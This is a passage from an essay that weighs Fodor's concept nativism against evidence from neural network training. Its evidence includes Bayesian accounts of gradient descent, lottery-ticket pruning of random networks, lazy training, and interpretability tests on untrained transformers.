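Rule and Piantadosi also mention a process that meets Fodor's own standard, because it lets a mind think a thought it couldn't think before. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't form a thought that needs six. If it learns to treat each group of three as a unit with its own symbol, it can express the same thought with two symbols. Fodor set such limits aside as uninteresting, but Rule and Piantadosi consider that a mistake, since every actual mind has them.

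A fall in R(c) might not be due to learning. Fodor could allow that a trigger or a pill supplies the missing bits. Rule and Piantadosi answer that in Bayesian models, a learner revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in, and that probability determines how many bits it takes to select the hypothesis. Rational changes of belief therefore change R(c) directly. This shows that a rational process *can* lower R(c), but copying trained weights into another network lowers it just as far without any reasoning. The Bayesian defense applies to gradient descent only if the training examples serve as evidence for its updates.

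## Whether gradient descent confirms hypotheses

Fodor counted a process as learning only if experience confirms a hypothesis. Bayesian statistics gives an exact account of confirmation, and several results connect gradient descent with Bayesian inference. If those results show that training is a kind of Bayesian inference, then the first step of Fodor's argument, that learning is hypothesis testing, is true of neural networks.

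### Two learners and a coin

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one. These are the posterior probabilities.

The textbook chapter *Learning as conditional inference* gives the example of a coin that is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time. The learner begins 99.9 percent sure that it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds that it is a trick coin by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so the probability rises to about 2 percent after five heads in a row, 38 percent after ten, and 94 percent after fifteen.

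Suppose a gradient learner has a single weight w and predicts heads with probability σ(w). It starts at w = 0, where it predicts heads with probability 0.5. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss −ln σ(w) for each head, its prediction after five heads is 0.83, while the Bayesian's is only 0.51. A smaller learning rate would change its prediction less, but it would still assign no probability to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Its single weight determines its current prediction and is all that it retains of the evidence.

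The Bayesian learner had both hypotheses from the start. Goodman et al. (2008) note that the standard Bayesian framework shows how to learn rationally given a space of hypotheses, but not where that space comes from. A nativist would welcome a finding that gradient descent is Bayesian for this reason.

### The most probable weights

The simplest link between the two kinds of learner takes only a few lines of algebra. Let f(x;θ) be a network's output for input x. Suppose that each right answer y is this output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² (a number unrelated to the curve σ). Suppose also that, before any data, each weight has a Gaussian prior centered on zero with variance τ². Then:

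likelihood ∝ exp(−Σ(y − f(x;θ))² / 2σ²)

prior ∝ exp(−‖θ‖² / 2τ²)

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The posterior is proportional to the product of the two, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

−ln posterior = Σ(y − f(x;θ))² / 2σ² + ‖θ‖² / 2τ² + constant

The most probable weights are the ones that make this sum smallest. Multiplying it by σ² and dropping the constant doesn't change which weights those are, and gives:

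½Σ(y − f(x;θ))² + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ = σ²/τ²

Engineers often use this loss anyway. Its first term is squared error, and its second penalizes large weights. In the card network's loss, −ln y and −ln(1 − y) are already negative log-likelihoods. Minimizing that loss without a penalty amounts to using a flat prior.

The simplest example has one weight θ, which is itself the prediction. If σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, then λ = 4, and the loss is lowest when θ equals the sum of the n measurements divided by n + 4. A single measurement of 10 gives θ = 2, four that average 10 give θ = 5, and thirty-six that average 10 give θ = 9. As n grows, the evidence counts for more relative to the prior, at exactly the rate Bayes' theorem requires.

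But Bayesian updating also shows how confident to be in the estimate. The variance of the posterior falls from 0.8 after one measurement to 0.5 after four and 0.1 after thirty-six. Gradient descent finds only the peak of the posterior, which is why *MCMC* (2025) distinguishes it from methods that sample the whole distribution. In a network, it may not even find the highest peak, because it can get stuck at a lower one.

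The algebra also shouldn't be given too much weight, because anyone can turn a loss L into a "posterior" by declaring the probability of θ to be proportional to e^−L. The same method would let us describe a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as finding its most probable position. The squared-error case is stronger because the noise and the prior have meanings of their own, but a network can reach the minimum whether or not anyone interprets the loss this way.

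### Training as sampling

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, made a stronger claim. Stochastic gradient descent computes the slopes for each update from a small random batch of examples, so they are noisy. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights approach a minimum and then keep bouncing around it. Mandt and colleagues worked out when the weights visit each setting roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

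They assumed that the noise is Gaussian and the same throughout the region where the weights bounce, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss around the minimum is shaped like a bowl. For a single weight, let a be the curvature of the bowl, b² the variance of the slope across examples, S the batch size, N the number of examples and η the learning rate. The weight then bounces with variance ηb²/(2Sa). When η is 2S/(Nb²), this variance is 1/(Na), which equals the variance of the posterior.

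When there are many weights, a single learning rate often can't suit every direction. Mandt and colleagues measured the mismatch by a divergence that is zero when the two distributions are identical. In a linear regression on 4,898 wines, the divergence was 18.7 with the best single learning rate and 0.7 when they corrected for the noise in all directions. On a set of 45,730 proteins, it was 1,000.9 without the correction and 1.8 with it. None of these tests used a neural network, and the full correction is impractical for large models because the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights.

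The more important limit is that the theory describes only what happens after the part of training that matters most to Fodor. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail in the early phase, when the weights are still moving toward a minimum, and that it is hard to say anything general about that phase. But a network that has reached a minimum already has most of the features it needs to do its task. In the family-tree network, the unit for generation must have formed before the weights reached a minimum.

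Sampling also doesn't seem necessary for learning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes stochastic gradient descent as sampling at a "temperature" set by the learning rate and the batch size. It treats gradient descent on all the examples at once as the zero-temperature limit, where there is no sampling. Yet such training, when it works, generalizes nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent.

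Some writers still state the strong claim with little qualification. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) says that we may be performing approximate Bayesian inference when we train a network, "whether we realize it or not". *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) says that the simplest version of the match between gradient descent and Bayesian inference requires noise that is equally strong in every direction and stays the same as the weights change. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it "likely false" that training in practice draws weights from the posterior. Even a method with the right noise would take unrealistically long to explore the weight space.

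### A million trained networks

Training might still match the posterior in a looser way, over the functions that networks compute. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times, each time starting from new random weights and stopping when it got all 10,000 training images right. They defined the trained network's function as its answers on 100 new images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

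The Bayesian side of the comparison involves drawing weights at random, discarding every network that gets a training image wrong, and counting the functions that the remaining networks compute. This is infeasible with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the result with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

The two distributions were close. The 913 functions found in both accounted for 97.7 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each distribution, and their probabilities in the two typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.88 percent for training and 1.61 percent for the Bayesian samples.

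The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues gave a random label to 20 percent of the training images. The functions found by both Bayesian sampling and training still made up 99.3 percent of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. They think the match depends on a few functions being overwhelmingly more probable than the rest, and the random labels reduced that difference in probability.

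Later work supports the result for larger data sets and limits it for small ones. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) carried out the recipe by drawing random networks and keeping those with no training errors. According to Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), these networks did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent, but the experiments used at most 32 training examples. Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Among the weight settings that fit all the training images, they estimated how many reach each level of accuracy on new images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images grew. Pakman and colleagues also object that the infinite-width assumption behind the earlier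 comparison doesn't apply directly to practical networks.

With enough data, training often ends roughly where guessing and checking would have ended, but it doesn't follow that training is guessing and checking. Mingard and colleagues suggest that a function which occupies a large volume of weight space is also easy to reach from many starting points. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, which tends to arrive first at the shapes that random sequences produce most often. The comparison counts against treating the similar results as a sign that training confirms hypotheses, since nobody thinks that an evolving RNA molecule tests hypotheses about its shape.

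### Flat directions

The bowl-shaped minimum in the 2017 theory describes a network's loss poorly. In the card network, if c2 is zero, the three numbers that feed h2 can take any values without affecting the output, so the loss is flat in three directions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian statistics to such cases.

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of weight settings with a loss below some threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, each between −½ and ½. If the loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is u² alone, they form a strip with an area of 0.02. Making the threshold 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10, because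 the disc's area is proportional to the threshold and the strip's to its square root. The learning coefficients are the exponents, 1 and ½.

With enough data, a Bayesian learner favors solutions with low learning coefficients, and these solutions also generalize best. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected error on new data is the learning coefficient divided by the number of examples. But the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, and engineers train networks by gradient descent.

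Recent work partly closes this gap. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a version of training with added noise is drawn toward flatter regions. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as a particle diffusing through a porous material. They find that the weights settle into a modified posterior that gives extra probability to settings that are easy to reach, because gradient descent "simply cannot reasonably reach" others. Their experiments support this account.

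Hennick and De Baerdemacker's result holds where the learning coefficient is roughly constant. They note that this tends to be true away from phase transitions, the moments when the coefficient changes sharply. *Math for AI safety* describes these transitions as the moments when new internal structure forms, and *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that changes in the coefficient accompany qualitative changes in a model's behavior. The Bayesian description is therefore least secure when the network may be acquiring a new representation.

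### Fitting a description and testing a hypothesis

Even if a future theory removed all these limits, fitting the formula for a Bayesian posterior would not be enough to make training hypothesis testing. A speck of dust in still water also moves at random under a steady pull, and over time the share it spends at each height follows the same kind of formula, though the speck has no hypothesis about height. The case for confirmation therefore has to rest on what training does with the examples.

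The case that gradient descent confirms hypotheses is fairly good. At any moment the network's weights imply definite predictions, which the right answers can contradict. The size and direction of each correction depend on the error. In the example with one weight, training balances new evidence against the prior just as a rational statistician would. *Math for AI safety* also mentions that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of one Bayesian rule.

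A learner can test hypotheses without comparing rivals, so having only one setting of its weights at a time doesn't disqualify a network. Many cognitive scientists think that people approximate Bayesian inference by generating one hypothesis at a time and keeping or replacing it. If they are right, a rule that excluded networks for this reason would exclude people too.

More tellingly, those methods evaluate a candidate before they adopt it. Gradient descent uses the current weights' errors to construct the next weights, and adopts those without testing them first. The single update on the green circle made the network worse at green triangles, but the procedure didn't check for that. In gradient descent the evidence produces the new weights, whereas in Fodor's account the learner first frames a hypothesis and the evidence then raises or lowers their confidence in it.

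A single network also doesn't contain the posterior that Mingard and colleagues estimated. The posterior gives a probability to every possible function, and each trained network computes only one of those functions. After training, a network has no record of how probable its own function was or which functions were next most probable, so if anyone in the experiment weighed the alternatives, the researchers did.

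Even setting this aside, the confirmed hypothesis would be the wrong kind for Fodor, whose learner confirms something about a *concept's* content, such as that GREEN applies to green things. Mingard and colleagues defined a function by its answers on test images, so their result is about whole patterns of answers. The tidy solution and its sign-flipped version give the same answers to every card, although h1 responds to flurgs in one and to everything else in the other. Evidence about answers therefore supports both equally and can't explain in terms of content why h1 came to respond to flurgs.

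A nativist who appeals to these results must therefore choose between two senses of "hypothesis". In the loose sense, a hypothesis is any setting of the weights that makes predictions. Training tests hypotheses of this kind, but a network can reach such a setting without having had the relevant concept beforehand. In the strict sense, a hypothesis is a thought that contains the concept, so testing one requires having the concept already. The circularity argument depends on the strict sense, but the Bayesian results give no evidence that networks test hypotheses of that kind.

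### Hypotheses reached by luck

Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, accepts Fodor's claims that learning a concept means testing hypotheses and that the hypothesis must contain the concept. He denies only that the learner must already have had the concept.

Fodor assumes that anyone able to think of something as a C has the concept C. To apply this premise, he has to infer that a learner who did think of something as a C was able to. Deigan argues that this inference fails when luck is involved. A terrible golfer who hits a hole-in-one off a tree didn't have the ability to hit one, and someone who draws ball 58 at random from a bag of 10,000 wasn't able to draw that ball in particular. Similarly, a learner might think of a hypothesis through a random process without having had the ability to think it. If the hypothesis fits the evidence well, the learner keeps it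 and becomes able to think it reliably.

Deigan's example is a computer model by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum of how children learn about magnets. The child's theory at first divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. A random change to the theory adds a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which don't attract one another. The new theory predicts the child's observations better, so it replaces the old one, and the child now has the concept MAGNETIC. Deigan's answer to the worry that a random process can't be rational is that the child keeps the randomly generated theory because of the evidence.

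The argument is weakest at the stage where the child evaluates the new theory, because this takes systematic work with the concept and doesn't look like luck. Deigan replies by comparing the child to a golfer who lands near the hole by a fluke and then sinks an easy putt. The putt took skill, but the golfer still isn't able to play the whole hole that well. Deigan is right about the golfer, but thoughts may be different. Fodor could say that the child had the concept from the moment the random change produced it, and that confirmation only stopped the child from losing it. Deigan admits that some learners might be able to think a thought again as soon as they have generated it once.

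If that happened, Fodor would still be right that the child had the concept before confirming anything. But the child would have had it only since the random change, so we could conclude nothing from this about what was in the child's mind before learning began.

Networks have two obvious sources of luck: their random starting weights and the random choice of examples for each update. Whether this is luck of Deigan's kind depends on what we are trying to explain. Any exact set of final weights is extremely improbable, but training often produces the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the runs on correctly labeled digits. Features can be just as regular. NETtalk separated vowels from consonants with all three sets of random starting weights that Sejnowski and Rosenberg tried. An outcome that training produces nearly every time isn't lucky in the way a hole-in-one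 is.

Luck plays a larger part in the runs with random labels, where training found many functions that were individually rare. It also matters in the card network, where training reaches a solution from some starting points and gets stuck from others. But the noise in an update isn't a proposed change that is then kept or discarded. The random search described earlier keeps a change only if the loss falls, so it is much closer to Deigan's model.

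Deigan's account needs luck because his learner thinks the hypothesis before confirming it, and he has to block the inference that the learner could already think it. Gradient descent doesn't need luck, because earlier errors help produce the network's new feature. The feature's appearance is therefore no sign that the untrained network could already use it.

One can also defend the claim that primitive concepts are learned by hypothesis testing without appealing to luck. A learner notices that some fruits look and taste alike and supposes that *some* hidden property explains this. The hypothesis uses only concepts the learner already has, such as PROPERTY and EXPLAIN. If it holds up, the learner coins a new mental name for the property, whatever it turns out to be. The name has no parts, so the concept is primitive, and the similarities that led to it are only evidence about where it applies.

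A hidden unit resembles such a name in some ways. It stands for nothing in particular before training, and in the family-tree network one unit came to stand for generation, a property that was not explicitly given in any input but that helped explain which triples were true. But the fruit learner starts with the thought that there is a property to find. Nothing in the family-tree network represented that thought, and an engineer had supplied the blank units.

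## How much the architecture and initial weights already contain

Before training, a network has not only blank units but also an architecture and a full set of random weights. Researchers have found accurate image classifiers inside large untrained networks, and readable features inside untrained language models. A nativist could take these findings as evidence that training only uncovers what is already there.

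### Accurate networks inside random ones

Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights, which amounts to setting them to zero. Engineers usually prune a trained network to make it smaller. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) pruned networks whose weights were still random and left the remaining weights unchanged.

Their method gives every weight a score. In each layer, the network uses only the weights with the highest scores, say the top 30 percent. Gradient descent adjusts the scores while the weights stay fixed. The true slope for a score is nearly always zero, because a tiny change in a score rarely changes which weights are in the top 30 percent. The method instead uses the weight's ordinary slope multiplied by the weight itself.

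The update on the green circle in the nine-parameter network illustrates this. There, c1 was 0.5 and its slope was −0.286, so the slope for its score is the product, −0.143, and the score rises. For c2, which was −0.4 with a slope of −0.174, the product is 0.070 and the score falls. The right answer was yes, and c1 raises the output while c2 lowers it, so the method becomes more likely to keep c1 and delete c2.

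Ramanujan and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using a standard image network called Wide ResNet-50.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34 (a smaller network), trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights of equal size, pruned | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, normally distributed random weights, pruned | 20.6 million | 67.95% |

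The best pruned random network matched the accuracy of a trained network of about the same size. Before pruning, a random network does no better than guessing. On a smaller set of photographs, accuracy also rose when the researchers widened the random network but left the same number of weights after pruning, so having more weights to choose from helped by itself.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that large enough random networks almost certainly contain such subnetworks. For any target network whose weights aren't too large, a random network with twice as many layers and enough units in each will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output is as close to the target's as one likes on every input.

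The proof replaces each connection in the target with a path through two random weights whose product is close to the weight it has to imitate. Suppose that weight is 0.6, and the random weights lie anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The product of two such weights falls between 0.59 and 0.61 about once in 200 tries, so a thousand candidate paths will include a suitable one more than 99 percent of the time. Deleting the other paths leaves the imitation. (The full proof uses two paths for each connection, one for positive inputs and one for negative.)

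Later work extends the result to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently large random attention mechanism contains a close approximation of any given smaller one. The paper extends the proof to whole transformers, but only those without the normalization layers that transformers normally have.

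### Whether the search is the learning

Suppose someone writes down 500 letters at random. There is a better than 99 percent chance that one could cross out all but nine of them and leave "doorknobs", and about the same chance for "crocodile", "telephone" or any other string of nine letters. Because the page contains nearly all of these strings, picking one out takes about 42 bits, as much information as spelling the word on a blank sheet. The random letters therefore save no work, and by Rule and Piantadosi's measure the page possesses almost none of the word.

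A random network's weights are generated without any information about the photographs, so whatever the network gets right about them after pruning must depend on the choice of which weights to keep. There are about 2^61,000,000 ways to keep 30 percent of 69 million weights, so that choice can carry up to 61 million bits.

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built every layer of a translation network from one random matrix by deleting different weights for each layer. With word representations from an already trained model, the network reached 98 percent of a small trained transformer's translation score. The layers differed only in which weights were missing, so the random matrix can't explain why they did different jobs.

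Kumar, Luo and Sellke make a similar point formally in *No Free Prune* (2024). They define a pruned network's effective number of parameters as the number of weights it keeps plus the mutual information between the choice of weights and the data, which is the number of bits the choice reveals about the data. On their view, a choice based on the data is itself a set of learned yes-or-no parameters. If a search keeps 5 percent of a million weights, only 50,000 remain, but the choice can carry up to 286,000 bits. Their theorem is about how smoothly a network can fit noisy data, and they apply it to pruned networks that are then trained further. The reasoning seems even more compelling when the weights stay random, because then only the choice depends on the data.

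The theory also helps to explain why it is hard to choose which weights to keep before training a network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. The smaller network could then train to the accuracy of the original. But this method requires training the full network first, usually several times, as *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) points out. Kumar and colleagues report that popular methods for making the choice before any training barely do better than deleting weights at random.

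The initial values do matter, though. When Frankle and Carbin assigned new random values to the weights that remained after pruning, accuracy began to drop once 21.1 percent of the weights were left. With the original values, it didn't begin to drop until only 2.9 percent were left. The original values were useful, as a nativist might say, but only in combination with a choice of which weights to keep, and that choice was based on training from those values.

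Searching for a subnetwork therefore seems to be a way of learning. Different correct answers would have led to a different subnetwork, and the network's own errors guided the search. These are the same two properties that distinguished ordinary gradient descent from copying and luck. A nativist can accept this and say that the network learned *which* of its existing features to use, but whether that is right depends on what the search deletes.

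Deleting whole hidden units does not change how the remaining units respond to any input, so their features were there beforehand. In the card task, a hidden unit with two random incoming weights has a one in four chance that both are positive, and in that case some cut-off on its activity separates flurgs from other cards. A layer of 100 random units would contain about 25 like this.

Deleting individual weights can produce features that no unit had before. At the arbitrary starting weights of the card network, h2 is 0.378 for a green circle, 0.450 for a card with neither property, and 0.525 for a green triangle, so no cut-off on h2 can separate green cards from the rest. If we delete b2, the weight from the triangular input, and leave the other weights unchanged, h2 becomes 0.378 for every green card and 0.450 for every other card, so a cut-off between those values now separates them.

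Malach and colleagues showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, deleting whole units is only as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training the output weights. Neither method can efficiently imitate even a single unit with freely chosen weights, because the number of random units or the size of their output weights may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This problem doesn't appear in the card task, which has only two inputs. With 100 inputs, a unit that responds whenever at least one is on needs 100 positive weights, and a random unit has them with probability 1 in 2^100. Deleting individual weights avoids this limit. The accurate image networks were made that way, so they are poor evidence that learning selects among ready-made features.

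### Lazy training and feature learning

Ordinary training changes the weights themselves, but it might change each one so little that the hidden features stay almost as they were. Researchers call this lazy training. Let θ₀ stand for the starting weights and f(x;θ) for the network's output total on input x, before the final curve. Close to the starting weights:

f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

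The first term is the untrained network's output. In the second, ∇f(x;θ₀) lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight, and the dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding the products. The slopes depend on the input, but training doesn't change them because they are calculated at the starting weights. They act as a fixed set of features, and training only determines how much of each to add.

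In the card network, this formula predicts the result of the first update almost perfectly, giving an output of 0.708 on the green circle when the true output is 0.709. But it can't describe the whole of training. If the formula were exact, getting all four cards right with even 73 percent confidence would require moving the weights a distance of at least 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The real network can reach the tidy solution, which is only 59 away, because its slopes change during training.

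A wide network can be lazy because it has so many weights that tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the output. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that under a certain scaling of the weights, the formula becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. A year later, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed that laziness results from the scaling and can occur in networks of any width. They also found that standard image networks performed worse when trained lazily. In 2021, Yang and Hu described a different scaling under which even infinitely wide networks change their features.

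Lazy training fits the view that training only selects among fixed options better than the weight-space argument does, because it fixes the features themselves and not just the set of possible features. It also resembles Fodor's picture of a learner who builds complex concepts from primitives. However, the fixed features in a lazy network are slopes at random weights, such as c1h1(1 − h1)x1, and nobody would call that a concept. A network that learned to recognize dogs this way would have combined thousands of features that mean nothing individually. The nativist would be right that its hidden features weren't new, but those features wouldn't be innate concepts.

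Feature learning, in which the hidden features do change, as they did in the family-tree network, suits the view that training creates new representations.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, studied a case between the two. They trained only the embeddings and output layer of a small transformer and left its middle layers random. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent each token (a word, part of a word, or other symbol) and its position in the input. The tasks were addition in which sums wrap around to zero at 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance.

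| Task | Only the output layer trained | Embeddings and output layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 17.7% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before training, and need only a suitable code for their inputs and outputs. That fairly describes the second column. But if the random layers already turned ordinary inputs into the right features, training the output layer alone would have been enough, and in the first column it fell far short on three of the four tasks.

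Much of what the network learned is in its trained embeddings. In the first task, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers around circles, which suits addition that wraps around. The random layers could use this arrangement, but training produced it. The random layers also helped much less when a task had no general procedure to exploit. On a task that required memorizing arbitrary pairings of numbers, the partly random network learned 4.5 percent of them, while a fully trained one learned 80.5 percent.

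### Readable features in untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders have become a common way to look for learned features in language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the features they find are a product of the model's training. They applied autoencoders to several versions of the Pythia models:

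- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings and output layer
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding each time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice

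To score a feature, another language model read passages that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained version and all three random versions overlapped. The control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did noticeably worse than the trained ones.

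The control suggests that the readable features in a random network come from consistent input embeddings. The network scrambles the embedding for "dog" in much the same way each time, so a feature for that word can survive. When the embedding changes at every appearance, no consistent pattern remains. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models tended to respond to just one or a few at every depth.

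A feature that responds only to the token "dog" is not evidence that an untrained network has the concept DOG. The engineers who divided the text into tokens had already given "dog" its own input, just as whoever set up the card task supplied green as x1. Heap and colleagues also trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens of text, so finding even this feature took a lot of data.

The result does more to weaken a common argument on the other side, because finding a readable feature in a trained model with an autoencoder doesn't show that training put it there. Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may find something extra in trained models, but argue that high average scores can't show it. They mention earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, in which one knight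 attacks two pieces at once, isn't tied to any single token, so a feature for it is a better test of what training adds than a feature for a word.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied trained language models using autoencoders that were partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Two random directions in that 2,304-dimensional layer usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the features could hardly move. Yet the best of the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about equally well when the researchers used their features to edit the model's behavior, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that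 autoencoders may train lazily, meaning that they stay close to their random starting weights.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth kind recovered 43 percent of the features, and almost all of them when every feature was equally common. Autoencoders can therefore find real features, but researchers can't tell from the usual scores whether they have. To show that a network learned a feature, researchers need to compare the network with its untrained version and find evidence for the feature that doesn't depend on a single autoencoder.

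### Innate machinery and innate concepts

Laurence and Margolis, who defend a moderate nativism in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), use the term "acquisition base" for the unlearned psychological traits from which all learning starts. A network's counterpart would be its architecture, initialization and update rule. Every learner needs an acquisition base, so the mere fact that a network has one can't count in favor of nativism.

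According to Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, the disagreement between empiricists and nativists is about what kind of thing is innate. Empiricists accept few if any innate concepts and think people acquire nearly all their concepts through a small number of general-purpose systems. On their view, people acquire concepts of number and agency in the same way, and the concepts differ because they come from different experiences. Nativists hold that people also have many innate concepts, many innate systems specialized for particular subjects, or both. Some of these specialized systems may be for learning. For example, an innate system for food could help a child learn what to eat, even though the concepts PASTA and BONBON are not innate.

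We can use this to classify the biases that engineers build into networks. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a detector learned in one corner works everywhere else. This builds in a strong assumption about how images are laid out but none about what they show, and it helps with dogs as much as with handwritten digits. Attention builds in even less. Convolution is somewhat specialized, because it suits inputs arranged in a grid, but it is much more general than a system for faces or food. A layer wired by an engineer to detect faces would count in favor of nativism, even if the rest of the network had to learn how to use its output.

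One can test how general an endowment is by keeping it the same and changing the experience. Laurence and Margolis describe such an experiment on newborn ferrets. Surgeons redirected signals from the eyes to the brain area that normally handles hearing, and that area developed cells that responded to the orientation of what the ferrets saw. Many people take such results to favor empiricism, but Laurence and Margolis argue that the evidence on how brains rewire themselves supports nativism overall.

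The random networks look like general-purpose learners. Zhong and Andreas used the same kind of random layers for arithmetic, search and parentheses, and got grammatical, though mostly nonsensical, stories from them. We should expect this, since nobody chooses random weights with a subject in mind. If a network has a specialized endowment, it is more likely to be in the architecture or in the way engineers code the inputs and outputs. For example, NETtalk's output code gave every vowel a height.

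In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) argues that the success of neural networks supports a moderate empiricism that allows for all this. It accepts plenty of innate general machinery but no innate theories or concepts. His main target is the psychologist Gary Marcus's definition of empiricism. Marcus treats cognition as a function of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience, and defines an empiricist as someone who sets formats and innate knowledge to zero and keeps algorithms to a minimum. Buckner replies that hardly any empiricist has held this view, since even the strictest behaviorists assumed innate reflexes, senses and attentional biases.

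Buckner seems right about this. A convolutional network that learned to recognize dogs would be a success for empiricism by Buckner's standard, but at least a partial defeat by Marcus's, because its engineers gave it a useful format. Both would have to agree that nobody built in the concept DOG, which is what matters for Fodor's argument. Buckner also proposes a contest between systems programmed with abstract knowledge and systems given only general learning abilities, to see which do better or behave more like people. The contest could show how much innate knowledge is useful, but it wouldn't be needed to refute radical concept nativism, since one counterexample would be enough.

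Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, doubt that deep learning helps empiricists much. They argue that its limitations resemble those of behaviorism, and that machines will need a hybrid design, with some structure built in, to match human cognition. Their arguments from what networks couldn't do in 2021 will become outdated quickly, but their objection about data will last longer. If a network needs far more examples than any child receives, its success shows that general machinery can produce a representation, but not that children acquire theirs in this way.

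Childers and colleagues also describe how Quine, the leading empiricist of his day, came to rely on something innate. He had explained language learning by reward and repetition, but a child who hears "red" has to treat some new things as similar to the first example and others as different. Quine eventually appealed to a "preestablished harmony of people's private scales of perceptual similarity". Childers and colleagues think this concedes a good deal to nativism, and they compare these innate scales to the settings engineers choose for deep networks.

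The linear formula makes the parallel exact. In a lazy network, an update on one input changes the output on another in proportion to the dot product of their lists of slopes, ∇f(x;θ₀)·∇f(x′;θ₀). This number is a built-in measure of similarity. At the card network's starting weights, it is 1.58 for a green circle paired with itself and 1.60 for a green circle paired with a green triangle. By this measure the two shapes are practically the same before training, so learning "yes" for the circle also pushed the output for the triangle toward "yes", which was the wrong answer.

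Lazy training would keep that measure of similarity unchanged, and a nativist could fairly call it an innate constraint on what the network can easily learn. Feature learning changes it. In the tidy solution, for example, the card network's hidden layer no longer separates the two kinds of card that need a "yes". The network needs some measure of similarity to begin learning, but the initial measure can differ from the final one.

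## Which features form during training

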